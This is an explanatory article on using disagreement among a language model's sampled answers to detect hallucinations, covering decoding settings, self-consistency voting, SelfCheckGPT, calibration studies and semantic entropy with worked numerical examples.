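# Disagreement between sampled answers as a sign of hallucination, and what deterministic decoding removes

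## How a language model picks its words, and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. It may give different answers when asked the same factual question twice. Researchers treat this disagreement as a warning sign, because answers that vary are more often wrong than answers that stay the same. The sign is imperfect, since a model can repeat the same falsehood every time or give different answers that are all true.

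In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with freely available weights, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. Someone who asked only once would have seen a single precise date and no sign that it was wrong.

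According to Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, Mesut Cicek and colleagues took more than 700 hypotheses from scientific papers and asked ChatGPT whether research had supported each one, repeating the identical prompt ten times. The 2024 and 2025 models got about four in five right, but ChatGPT gave consistent answers for only 73% of the hypotheses.

### From scores to words

The unit of prediction is the token, a word or a fragment of one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the procedure step by step. The model reads all the text so far and computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

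$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution. Hydari and Iqbal give an example with a vocabulary of four tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At $T = 1$ the exponentials are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. At $T = 0.5$ the first token's probability rises to 0.869. At $T = 2$ it falls to 0.453 and the difference is spread over the other tokens, but the ranking of the tokens is the same at every temperature.

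The model computes these probabilities by arithmetic, so they stay the same if the weights, the input and the numerical conditions do. Chance comes in afterwards, when a separate procedure, the decoder, chooses one token. A sampling decoder lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a number in that range, and takes the token whose stretch of the line contains it. The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output is fully determined by a starting value, the seed. The decoder adds the token to the text, the model computes new scores for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

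Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Many interfaces label this "temperature zero", although the formula would divide by zero at $T = 0$. Software that accepts the setting usually switches to greedy or nearly greedy decoding instead of applying the formula.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, which falls between full sampling and greedy decoding. The method keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and draws the next token from the group. The group can contain anywhere from one token to a thousand, depending on how concentrated the probabilities are at that point. The method was meant to improve the prose, because always maximizing probability gave text that was too predictable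 and prone to repetition, while unrestricted sampling let in too many unlikely words.

Since each token becomes part of the input for the next, one early draw can change everything after it. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) represents the possible outputs as a tree that branches at every token. By chance alone, a model asked for the capital of Scotland might write "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh", or "It is Edinburgh", which means the same thing, or even "Glasgow", which is a different answer.

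Only differences in meaning matter for spotting errors, so it helps to have probabilities for meanings as well as for strings of words. The probability of an exact answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) add up the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing. They use these sums to calculate semantic entropy, their measure of how widely the probability is spread across meanings.

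### One question, four answers

Suppose someone asks a model what year a small museum opened. The model assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to four different years, A, B, C and D, where each probability is the total over all phrasings of that answer. At most one of these years is right, and the probabilities don't determine which one.

One sample reveals very little, because the sentence may sound equally assured whether the answer is A, which comes up 40% of the time, or D, which comes up 10%. Two independent samples agree with probability 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, so a second sample reveals the disagreement 70% of the time.

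Ten samples give a rough picture of the distribution. On average, A appears four times, B three times, C twice and D once, but individual runs of ten vary. All four years appear in only about 55% of runs, and B outnumbers A in about 28%. Ten samples still almost always show that the answers differ, because all ten agree in only about one run in 9,000.

Greedy decoding shows none of this. If the model writes only the year, and each year is a single token, greedy decoding returns A on every request. It would also return A every time if the model gave A a probability of 0.99.

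With longer answers, greedy decoding can miss the most probable meaning, because it picks the most probable token at each step. Suppose half of A's probability belongs to sentences that open with "It" and half to sentences that open with "The", while all of B's belongs to sentences that open with "In", and C and D have openings of their own. The first token is then "In", at 0.3 against 0.2 for each of A's openings, so the greedy answer is B even though A is more probable. "The model's top answer" can therefore mean either the most probable meaning or the answer that greedy decoding produces.

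The decoding settings also change how much the sampled answers disagree. If each year is again a single token, the probabilities are as follows.

| Setting | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

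Top-p at 0.9 removes D altogether, because A, B and C together already reach 0.9. Herbold and Lemmerich say that choosing a temperature amounts to choosing a different language model. That is the right way to think about it when measuring spread, because a figure for disagreement means little without the settings that produced it.

Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1, with top-p at 0.9 and each token chosen from the 50 most likely. They sampled one more answer at temperature 0.1 as the model's best attempt and graded it for accuracy. In the museum example, the model would return A about 95% of the time at temperature 0.1. Their procedure therefore kept the graded answer almost fixed and used the separate samples at temperature 1 as evidence of its reliability.

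### Hallucination and confabulation

In the broad sense, a hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported, whatever its cause. Kalai and colleagues use the word in nearly the same way, for plausible falsehoods. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, would reserve it for errors that a model states without suitable qualification, so a wrong date introduced with "possibly" would count as a hypothesis. They want a model's stated confidence to match its consistency, so that "I am confident" means it would probably give the same answer if asked again. On this view, a hedge should convey how much the model's answers vary.

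Farquhar and colleagues instead narrow the term by cause. They single out confabulations, which are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes names KRAS G12D instead. OATML, the Oxford research group behind the work, turns the definition into a test in a post for general readers, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The test is to ask again with a different seed and see whether the answer changes.

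Other errors can look the same to a reader. A model that learned a common misconception from its training data will repeat it whatever the random seed. A model may also repeat an error across seeds because its reasoning has a systematic fault, or because it extends something it learned in training to a situation where it does not apply. Farquhar and colleagues also distinguish the case where training has rewarded a model for misleading people. They think grouping these mechanisms under one name is unhelpful, and they say their method does not help when outputs are systematically bad.

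The boundary between systematic and arbitrary errors is less clear in practice. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten independent trials it answered either 2 or 3. The correct count is one. This looks like a systematic failure, since the model was wrong every time, yet the wrong number varied between trials. Disagreement between the answers would have revealed the error even though none of them was correct. For the sotorasib question, by contrast, the samples included the correct answer. In both cases, arbitrariness is a property of the distribution and can't be detected from a single answer. For example, nothing about the string "15-06" marks it as a confabulation until it is compared with the other answers, "03-07" and "01-01".

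Models most naturally give arbitrary answers about facts that follow no pattern. A model cannot work out a stranger's birthday from a rule, as it can an unfamiliar plural. Kalai and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on hallucination. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from its first stage of training should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers tune models to score well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". A wild guess at a birthday therefore scores slightly better on average than admitting ignorance.

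Leading models still guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of difficult factual questions that instructs models to answer only when confident. It defines a "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not get fully right, including those it declined to answer. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% a few weeks earlier (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). The test, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, puts each question to a model only once, so it cannot show which wrong answers would change on a second attempt.

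### Scoring a detector

Methods that flag suspect answers are usually judged by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect method scores 1.

In this hypothetical example, a model shows the user one answer to each of five questions. For each question, a detector draws ten more samples and calculates the share that disagree with the answer shown. The results below are sorted from most to least suspect.

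| Share of samples that disagree | The answer shown |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | wrong |
| 0.4 | right |
| 0.2 | right |
| 0.1 | wrong (a common misconception) |
| 0 | right |

Two wrong answers and three right ones make six pairs. The wrong answer at the top outranks all three right ones, and the misconception outranks only the last, so the detector orders four of the six pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.67. Without the misconception, it would order every remaining pair correctly and score 1. Farquhar and colleagues similarly call their own results a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, because the grading counted every wrong answer, including the consistent ones that their method cannot catch.

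AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so it differs from calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. In an extreme case given by Yona and colleagues, a model that is right 60% of the time gives every answer a score of 0.6. These scores are perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Every pair of a right and a wrong answer is a tie, which counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.5.

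A disagreement detector is in the same position if it checks a greedy answer against ten more runs of an exactly repeatable greedy decoder. The share that disagrees is then zero for every question, whether the answer is true or false. The model may have given its answer a probability of only 0.4, but the repeated text doesn't show this. Greedy decoding is one of several methods called "deterministic", and some interfaces return more than the text, so the loss may be partial and may differ between users. If the spread of answers carries information about error, who loses it when a service only returns one fixed answer?

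## Agreement between answers as a measure of confidence

Deterministic decoding removes useful information only if disagreement between sampled answers is related to error. Early evidence of this relationship came from an attempt to improve models' answers to arithmetic problems. Researchers were using chain-of-thought prompting, in which a few worked examples lead a model to write out its reasoning before its answer, and they usually decoded that reasoning greedily. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) instead sampled many chains of reasoning for the same question and took the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency.

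### Voting over chains of reasoning

In one example, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, once after 20 miles and once 15 miles before the end, and Google's PaLM-540B has to work out how far apart the stops are. With greedy decoding, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled chain subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 and got 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20 and also got 25.

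A short program picks out whatever follows "The answer is" in each chain and ignores the reasoning. If the chains end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the method returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

The bracket equals 1 when a chain ends in answer $a$ and 0 otherwise, so $\hat{a}$ is the answer with the most votes.

Wang and colleagues expected majority voting over sampled chains of reasoning to work because different correct chains should reach the same answer, while incorrect ones should reach different answers. With 40 chains per question, PaLM's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, but by less than two points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

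They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the whole chain, adjusted for length. Accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed, at 74.1%, because the model gave right and wrong chains nearly the same probability. The number of chains that reached the same answer was a better guide to correctness than the probability of any one chain.

The vote picks an answer, and the size of the majority gives that answer a score. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) likewise distinguishes methods that combine repeated answers from methods that treat repetition as evidence about reliability.

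Choosing the most common answer works when the right answer gets more votes than any single wrong one, so it depends on how the wrong answers split. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives an example in which nine responses are drawn for a vote from a set of 20, of which eight are correct and 12 are wrong. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if all the wrong responses agree and 97.8% of the time if they all differ. A single response is right 40% of the time in either case, so voting can make a model much more accurate or much less.

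As for scoring, Wang and colleagues compared accuracy on GSM8K with the percentage of chains that agreed with the winning answer, and found the two highly correlated. They suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model does not know. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, write this vote share for $K$ samples as

$$\mathrm{SC} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$$

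Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to A, B, C and D as the year the museum opened. If ten samples match those proportions exactly, A wins with four votes, a vote share of 0.4. In another run, B might win with five votes, a share of 0.5.

The winning share is also too high on average, because the winner is often an answer that happened to be sampled more often than its probability would predict. In this example, the share averages 0.65 with two samples and about 0.48 with ten, although the most probable answer has a probability of only 0.40. Small samples also make the score coarse. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses eight samples per problem to measure calibration, so every share is a multiple of one eighth.

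### From agreement to truth

Treating a high vote share as a sign of truth assumes that the samples show how concentrated the model's distribution is, that a concentrated distribution reflects knowledge, and that what a model knows, in this sense, is usually true. The first premise is a matter of statistics, but the other two are empirical assumptions that may hold for one model or subject and fail for another.

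*Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) proves that an answer's frequency among independent responses is an unbiased estimate of the probability the model assigns to it, and that the estimate converges on that probability as responses accumulate. For an answer with probability 0.4, the typical error is about 0.15 with ten samples and 0.05 with a hundred. The proof requires independent draws under the same settings, so ten copies of one stored reply would count as a single draw. The proof applies equally to true and false answers, so to link frequency to correctness, the paper adds the condition that the spread of answers reflects real uncertainty about which one is correct.

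*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses how models learn to explain why agreement between answers might indicate confidence. Training text mentions Lionel Messi often, so after "Lionel Messi is a" a model should put most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally plausible, so the distribution is flat and a sampled word is likely to be wrong. On this account, a model concentrates its probability on one answer when the training text supports that answer repeatedly and consistently.

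But training can also concentrate a model's answers. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects that a model with confidence $p$ in an answer need not give that answer with frequency $p$, because always giving the most likely answer is more accurate. Suppose the museum probabilities match the evidence perfectly, so that A has a 40% chance of being right, B 30%, and so on. A model that samples from them is right 30% of the time, the same as the chance that two samples agree, while a model that always answers A is right 40% of the time. Training that rewards correct answers therefore pushes the model toward always answering A. A's vote share would rise from 0.4 to 1 even though the model had learned nothing more about the museum.

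Samples can agree on a wrong answer when a model has learned something false, such as a common misconception, and taking more samples does not help. In *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, Li and Long (2026) show that as the number of votes grows, the outcome converges exponentially fast to the model's most probable answer, whether right or wrong. They conclude that agreement certifies an answer's stability, not its correctness. If the museum opened in year B, a single sample is right 30% of the time, a vote among 100 samples about 10% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 almost never. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Li and Long found that wrong answers outvoted correct ones on more than a quarter of the problems for both models they tested.

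### SelfCheckGPT and longer texts

Counting votes requires answers short enough to match. A biography makes dozens of claims, and two sampled biographies of the same person will almost never share their wording. Manakul and colleagues developed SelfCheckGPT for long answers like these, and for models that return only text. The user takes one main response, draws further responses to the same prompt, and checks each sentence of the main response against each of them. A sentence that the other responses support scores near 0, and one that they contradict or leave out scores higher.

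The method has five variants, which differ in how they compare a sentence with a sample. One uses an entailment model, a small classifier trained to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another. With $r_i$ for the sentence and $S^1, \dots, S^N$ for the samples, its score is the average probability of contradiction:

$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{NLI}}(i) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{contradict} \mid r_i, S^n)$$

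The prompting variant asks a large language model whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is the average, so a sentence that gets 15 "no" and 5 "yes" answers scores 0.75. The question-answering variant generates multiple-choice questions about the sentence and checks whether the samples lead to the same answers. The n-gram variant builds a simple word-frequency model from all the responses and, in its best version, scores a sentence by its rarest word. The BERTScore variant measures how similar the sentence is to its closest match in each sample.

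Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about individual people. For each one, they generated the main passage at temperature 0 and 20 more at temperature 1. Farquhar and colleagues later used much the same setup. Human annotators judged 39.9% of the 1,908 sentences in Manakul and colleagues' main passages to be entirely hallucinated, 33.1% partly inaccurate and 27.0% accurate.

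The results use AUC-PR, the area under the precision–recall curve. This is roughly the share of flagged sentences that contain a falsehood, averaged over strict and loose thresholds. Random flagging scores 0.73 here because 73% of the sentences contained a falsehood. The last column gives the correlation between a method's average score for a passage and the annotators' average score.

| Method | Finding false sentences (AUC-PR) | Correlation by passage |
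|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, prompting | 0.934 | 0.78 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment model | 0.925 | 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT, rarest word | 0.856 | 0.65 |
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 0.843 | 0.61 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 0.820 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3's probability for the least likely token | 0.875 | 0.58 |
| Random | 0.730 | – |

The prompting and entailment-model variants did clearly better than GPT-3's own token probabilities. The other three did worse than those probabilities at finding false sentences, but matched or beat them at ranking whole passages. All five variants used the same samples, so much of the method's success depended on recognizing when two texts conflict.

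Manakul and colleagues also replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. For the prompting variant, this raised the passage correlation from 0.78 to 0.86. Checking against the model's own samples worked nearly as well as checking against a real reference, at least for a model that invented so much. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from one old model and one kind of text, and three quarters of the sentences contained errors. Scoring whole sentences is also imprecise, since one sentence can contain both a true claim and a false one.

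### Comparing every pair

SelfCheckGPT compares only the main response with the samples, while other measures compare all the answers with each other, a difference noted in *LUQ* (2024). *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) tested several measures of the second kind. It distinguishes uncertainty about a question, which depends on the whole set of answers, from confidence in one particular answer. The procedure samples a set of answers and gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1, based on either shared words or an entailment model. The question's uncertainty is the average dissimilarity over all pairs, and the confidence in an answer is its average similarity to the set.

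Suppose ten answers to a question about a museum name four different years, which appear four, three, two and one times. Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they give the same year and 0 if they don't. Of the 100 ordered pairs, counting each answer paired with itself, 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 30 match, so the uncertainty is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The confidence in A, the year given four times, is its vote share, 0.4.

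Pairwise measures become useful when answers partly overlap. A model asked which city had Zeus as its patron god might reply "Olympia" or "Greece", which are neither the same answer nor entirely different ones. Lin and colleagues also tested a measure that makes a soft count of distinct meanings from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the similarities. It gives exactly 4 for the museum example. It gave slightly more than 2 for ten answers about which band Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters belonged to, and almost 6 for ten about what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier.

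These scores separated easy questions from hard ones fairly well. LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, correctly answered 62% of the TriviaQA quiz questions overall, but around 90% of the half with the lowest average dissimilarity. For longer responses, *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) breaks each one into separate claims and measures how much the sets of claims overlap. Lin and colleagues note that all their measures become useless at temperature zero.

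### Is an answer given 70% of the time right 70% of the time?

Vote shares are calibrated if, among questions where the leading answer has a share of 0.7, that answer is right about 70% of the time. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) defines a stricter version that also covers the losing answers. If many questions had the same shares as the museum example, the leading answer would have to be right on 40% of them, the runner-up on 30%, and so on. Tests of language models usually cover only the leading answer.

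OpenAI ran such a test with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that each have a single answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four attempts by OpenAI models got it wrong. To measure calibration, the researchers asked a model the same question 100 times at temperature 1 and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model they tested, and the two were roughly equal for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The models were less well calibrated when asked to state their confidence as a percentage, and consistently overstated it. The frequency test matched answers as strings, so two spellings of a name could count as different answers and make a model look less consistent than it was.

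A year later, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) ran a much larger test in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1 and grouped the answers by meaning, using a second language model when simple text matching was not enough. They ran more than 650 experiments on SimpleQA, TriviaQA and two sets of math problems, with models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

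Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated in almost every case when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small ones did as well as large ones. Many instruction-tuned models, the kind people chat with, were not well calibrated. They were typically overconfident, so an answer they gave 70% of the time was right less often than that.

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for the good result. Suppose that on some group of questions a model puts 70% of its probability on its leading answer, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from that answer would improve the model's predictions of text, which is what its first stage of training optimizes. Training should therefore have already made this correction if it was easy to learn. It is easy to learn only if the model can estimate the distribution of its answers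 before it writes the first word. They proved parts of this argument and conjectured the rest. To test it, they trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. Models whose distributions were easy to predict were better calibrated.

The same explanation suggests that calibration should break down when later training optimizes something other than prediction, as it often does. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. A version that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor preferred answers over rejected ones, was much worse. This fits the objection in *Express Your Doubts*, since rewarding a model for its answers encourages it to concentrate on the best one whether or not its evidence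 justifies that.

Written-out reasoning is another exception to the pattern, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. Base models that reasoned step by step through GSM8K were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but only a weak plurality of samples gave it. An answer with a modest vote share can therefore be very reliable in the setting for which Wang and colleagues devised self-consistency. Instruction-tuned models were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder math set.

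The direction of the error also depends on the subject. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) studies panels of models that answered either independently or after exchanging messages. As estimates of accuracy, vote shares were often too low on TriviaQA and GSM8K and too high on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The pattern also changed with how the models communicated.

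The finding for o1-preview can't be assumed to hold for other models, and both calibration experiments predate today's leading models. Until someone has compared vote shares with known answers for the same model, settings and kind of question, it is safer to use them only to rank answers. If that comparison shows that answers with a share of 0.9 are right 70% of the time, a service can display 70% instead. Lin and colleagues found that a simple adjustment of this kind worked for their scores. No adjustment can help once training or greedy decoding has pushed every share to 1.

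## Semantic entropy: measuring disagreement in meaning

Counting votes only works if a program can tell when two answers are the same. This is easy for a year or the result of a sum, but models usually answer in sentences. Ten samples might give the same answer in ten different wordings, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". A program that compares strings would find ten answers with one vote each, just as it would if the model had named ten different cities.

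Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed grouping sampled answers by meaning before measuring how widely they spread, and called this measure semantic entropy. A year later, Farquhar and colleagues revised the method and tested it more widely in a paper in *Nature*.

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the possible outcomes. It is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of $n$, when all $n$ outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

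### From samples to a score

The method samples several answers to the same question and tests pairs of them for entailment. One statement entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. Two answers count as having the same meaning if each entails the other. Entailment in one direction is not enough, because a detailed answer entails a vaguer one. For example, "It opened on 1 October 1998" entails "It opened in 1998", but not the reverse.

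Kuhn and colleagues made these judgments with an entailment model, DeBERTa-large, which labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For the main experiments in their *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to choose among the same three labels. In both cases the model's input included the question as well as the answers, because an answer such as "Paris" is not a complete claim on its own.

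The algorithm goes through the answers in order and starts a group with the first one. It compares each later answer with the first member of every existing group, testing entailment in both directions. If both tests succeed, it adds the answer to that group, and if no group fits, it starts a new one. Ten answers require nine comparisons if they all have the same meaning and 45 if they all have different meanings.

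The next step adds up the probabilities within each group. If $x$ is the question, $s$ a possible answer and $c$ a meaning, then

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)$$

and semantic entropy is the entropy of these totals:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x)$$

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to three answers about the capital of France. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the entropy is 0.94 over both strings and meanings. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead, the entropy over strings is still 0.94, but the semantic entropy falls to 0.33 because the first two answers share a meaning, which has a probability of 0.9.

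No one can list every answer a model might give, so the sum covers only the sampled answers, and the algorithm rescales the group totals to add up to 1. Longer answers also get lower probabilities, even when the model is equally sure of each token. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 20-token answer only 0.12. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, which is 0.9 in both cases. They acknowledge that this adjustment has little theoretical justification. In the 2023 experiments, it had a large effect on one set of questions and none on the other.

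The two papers also weight the groups differently. The 2023 formula averages $-\ln P(c \mid x)$ over the groups, so a rare meaning counts as much as a common one. The *Nature* version weights each group by its probability. In the second Paris example, the 2023 formula gives 1.20 and the *Nature* version gives 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues say in their post for general readers that weighting by probability worked much better.

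Some services return text without any probabilities. For these, Farquhar and colleagues proposed discrete semantic entropy, which needs only counts. If $n_c$ of the $M$ sampled answers fall into group $c$, the score is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{discrete}}(x) = -\sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{M} \ln \frac{n_c}{M}$$

This is the entropy of the vote shares when answers vote for meanings instead of strings. In the *Nature* experiments, it detected errors about as well as the full version. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why. On average, the two versions assign almost identical probabilities to the groups. Token probabilities helped mainly when a very rare meaning appeared too often in the sample by chance.

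### Ten answers to the museum question

Suppose again that ten samples name four different years for the opening of a museum, and that the years appear four, three, two and one times. The four terms of the sum are 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to 1.28 nats. The table compares this case with others, assuming that no two of the ten answers are worded identically.

| Ten sampled answers | Group sizes | Entropy over strings | Discrete semantic entropy |
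|---|---|---|---|
| All name the same year | 10 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Four years | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2.30 | 1.28 |
| One year four times, six others once each | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.30 | 1.75 |
| Ten different years | 1 each | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Entropy over strings is 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10, in every row, so it cannot distinguish a model that always gives the same year from one that makes a fresh guess each time. Semantic entropy also captures more than the leading year's vote share, which is 40% in both middle rows, because it is higher in the row where the remaining votes are more scattered.

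Published scores use different units. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) takes logarithms to base 2, which turns 1.28 nats into 1.85 bits. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, which keeps scores between 0 and 1 and makes runs of different sizes easier to compare. The museum example then scores 0.56. The comparison is still not exact, because an even split between two meanings scores 0.30 with ten samples and 0.15 with a hundred, though the model is no more certain.

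In Lin and colleagues' terms, semantic entropy measures uncertainty about the question, so every sampled answer to that question gets the same score. If nine of ten samples agree in meaning and the user sees the tenth, which differs, the low score applies to that answer too. Reporting the share of samples that match the displayed answer, here 0.1, would show that the other nine disagree with it.

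### When the judge groups answers wrongly

A single wrong judgment can change the score a lot or hardly at all. Suppose ten answers all mean the same, but the judge wrongly puts one paraphrase in its own group. The groups become 9 and 1, and the score rises from 0 to 0.33. In the museum example, moving one answer from the second year's group to the first's changes the groups to 5, 2, 2 and 1 and lowers the score only from 1.28 to 1.22. Repeated mistakes change the score more. If the judge always treats the two leading years as the same, the groups become 7, 2 and 1, and the score falls to 0.80.

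Farquhar and colleagues give an example of each kind of error. They asked Meta's LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others only the year. The algorithm put the two versions in separate groups and flagged the answer as a likely confabulation, although they did not conflict and the reference answer was 1998. The opposite error occurred on a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames. The algorithm grouped "brain" with "central nervous system", which are different answers to that question, so the score was too low. Farquhar and colleagues advise anyone who uses the method to check real examples from their own application.

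Judges' measured error rates vary with the test. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found their judge 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% accurate on CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage. McCabe and colleagues used harder material, 131 questions with several correct answers each, such as naming a piece by Beethoven. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and a human annotator sorted the answers by meaning. Where the answers to a question differed in meaning, a newer version of DeBERTa agreed with the annotator on 85% of answer pairs, and a prompted GPT-4o-mini agreed on 84%.

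### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of early open models, on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA, sampling ten answers per question. With the largest OPT model, which had 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the distinct meanings reached 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the model produced 3.89 distinct meanings on average for questions it got wrong and 1.89 for those it got right.

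A sampling temperature of 0.5 worked best in those experiments. Answers varied too little at lower temperatures and became less accurate at higher ones. For the *Nature* experiments, Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and said that the method was not especially sensitive to such details. They also found that software bugs had made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been, so the figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

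The *Nature* experiments covered six models: LLaMA 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. Each answered 400 test questions from each of five sets:

- TriviaQA, which contains quiz questions
- SQuAD, which asks about Wikipedia passages
- BioASQ, which covers the life sciences
- NQ-Open, which comes from real Google searches
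- SVAMP, which contains elementary math word problems

Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that accompany some of these questions because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. The models answered each question ten times, in a single sentence each time, and GPT-4 graded a separate low-temperature answer against the reference answer.

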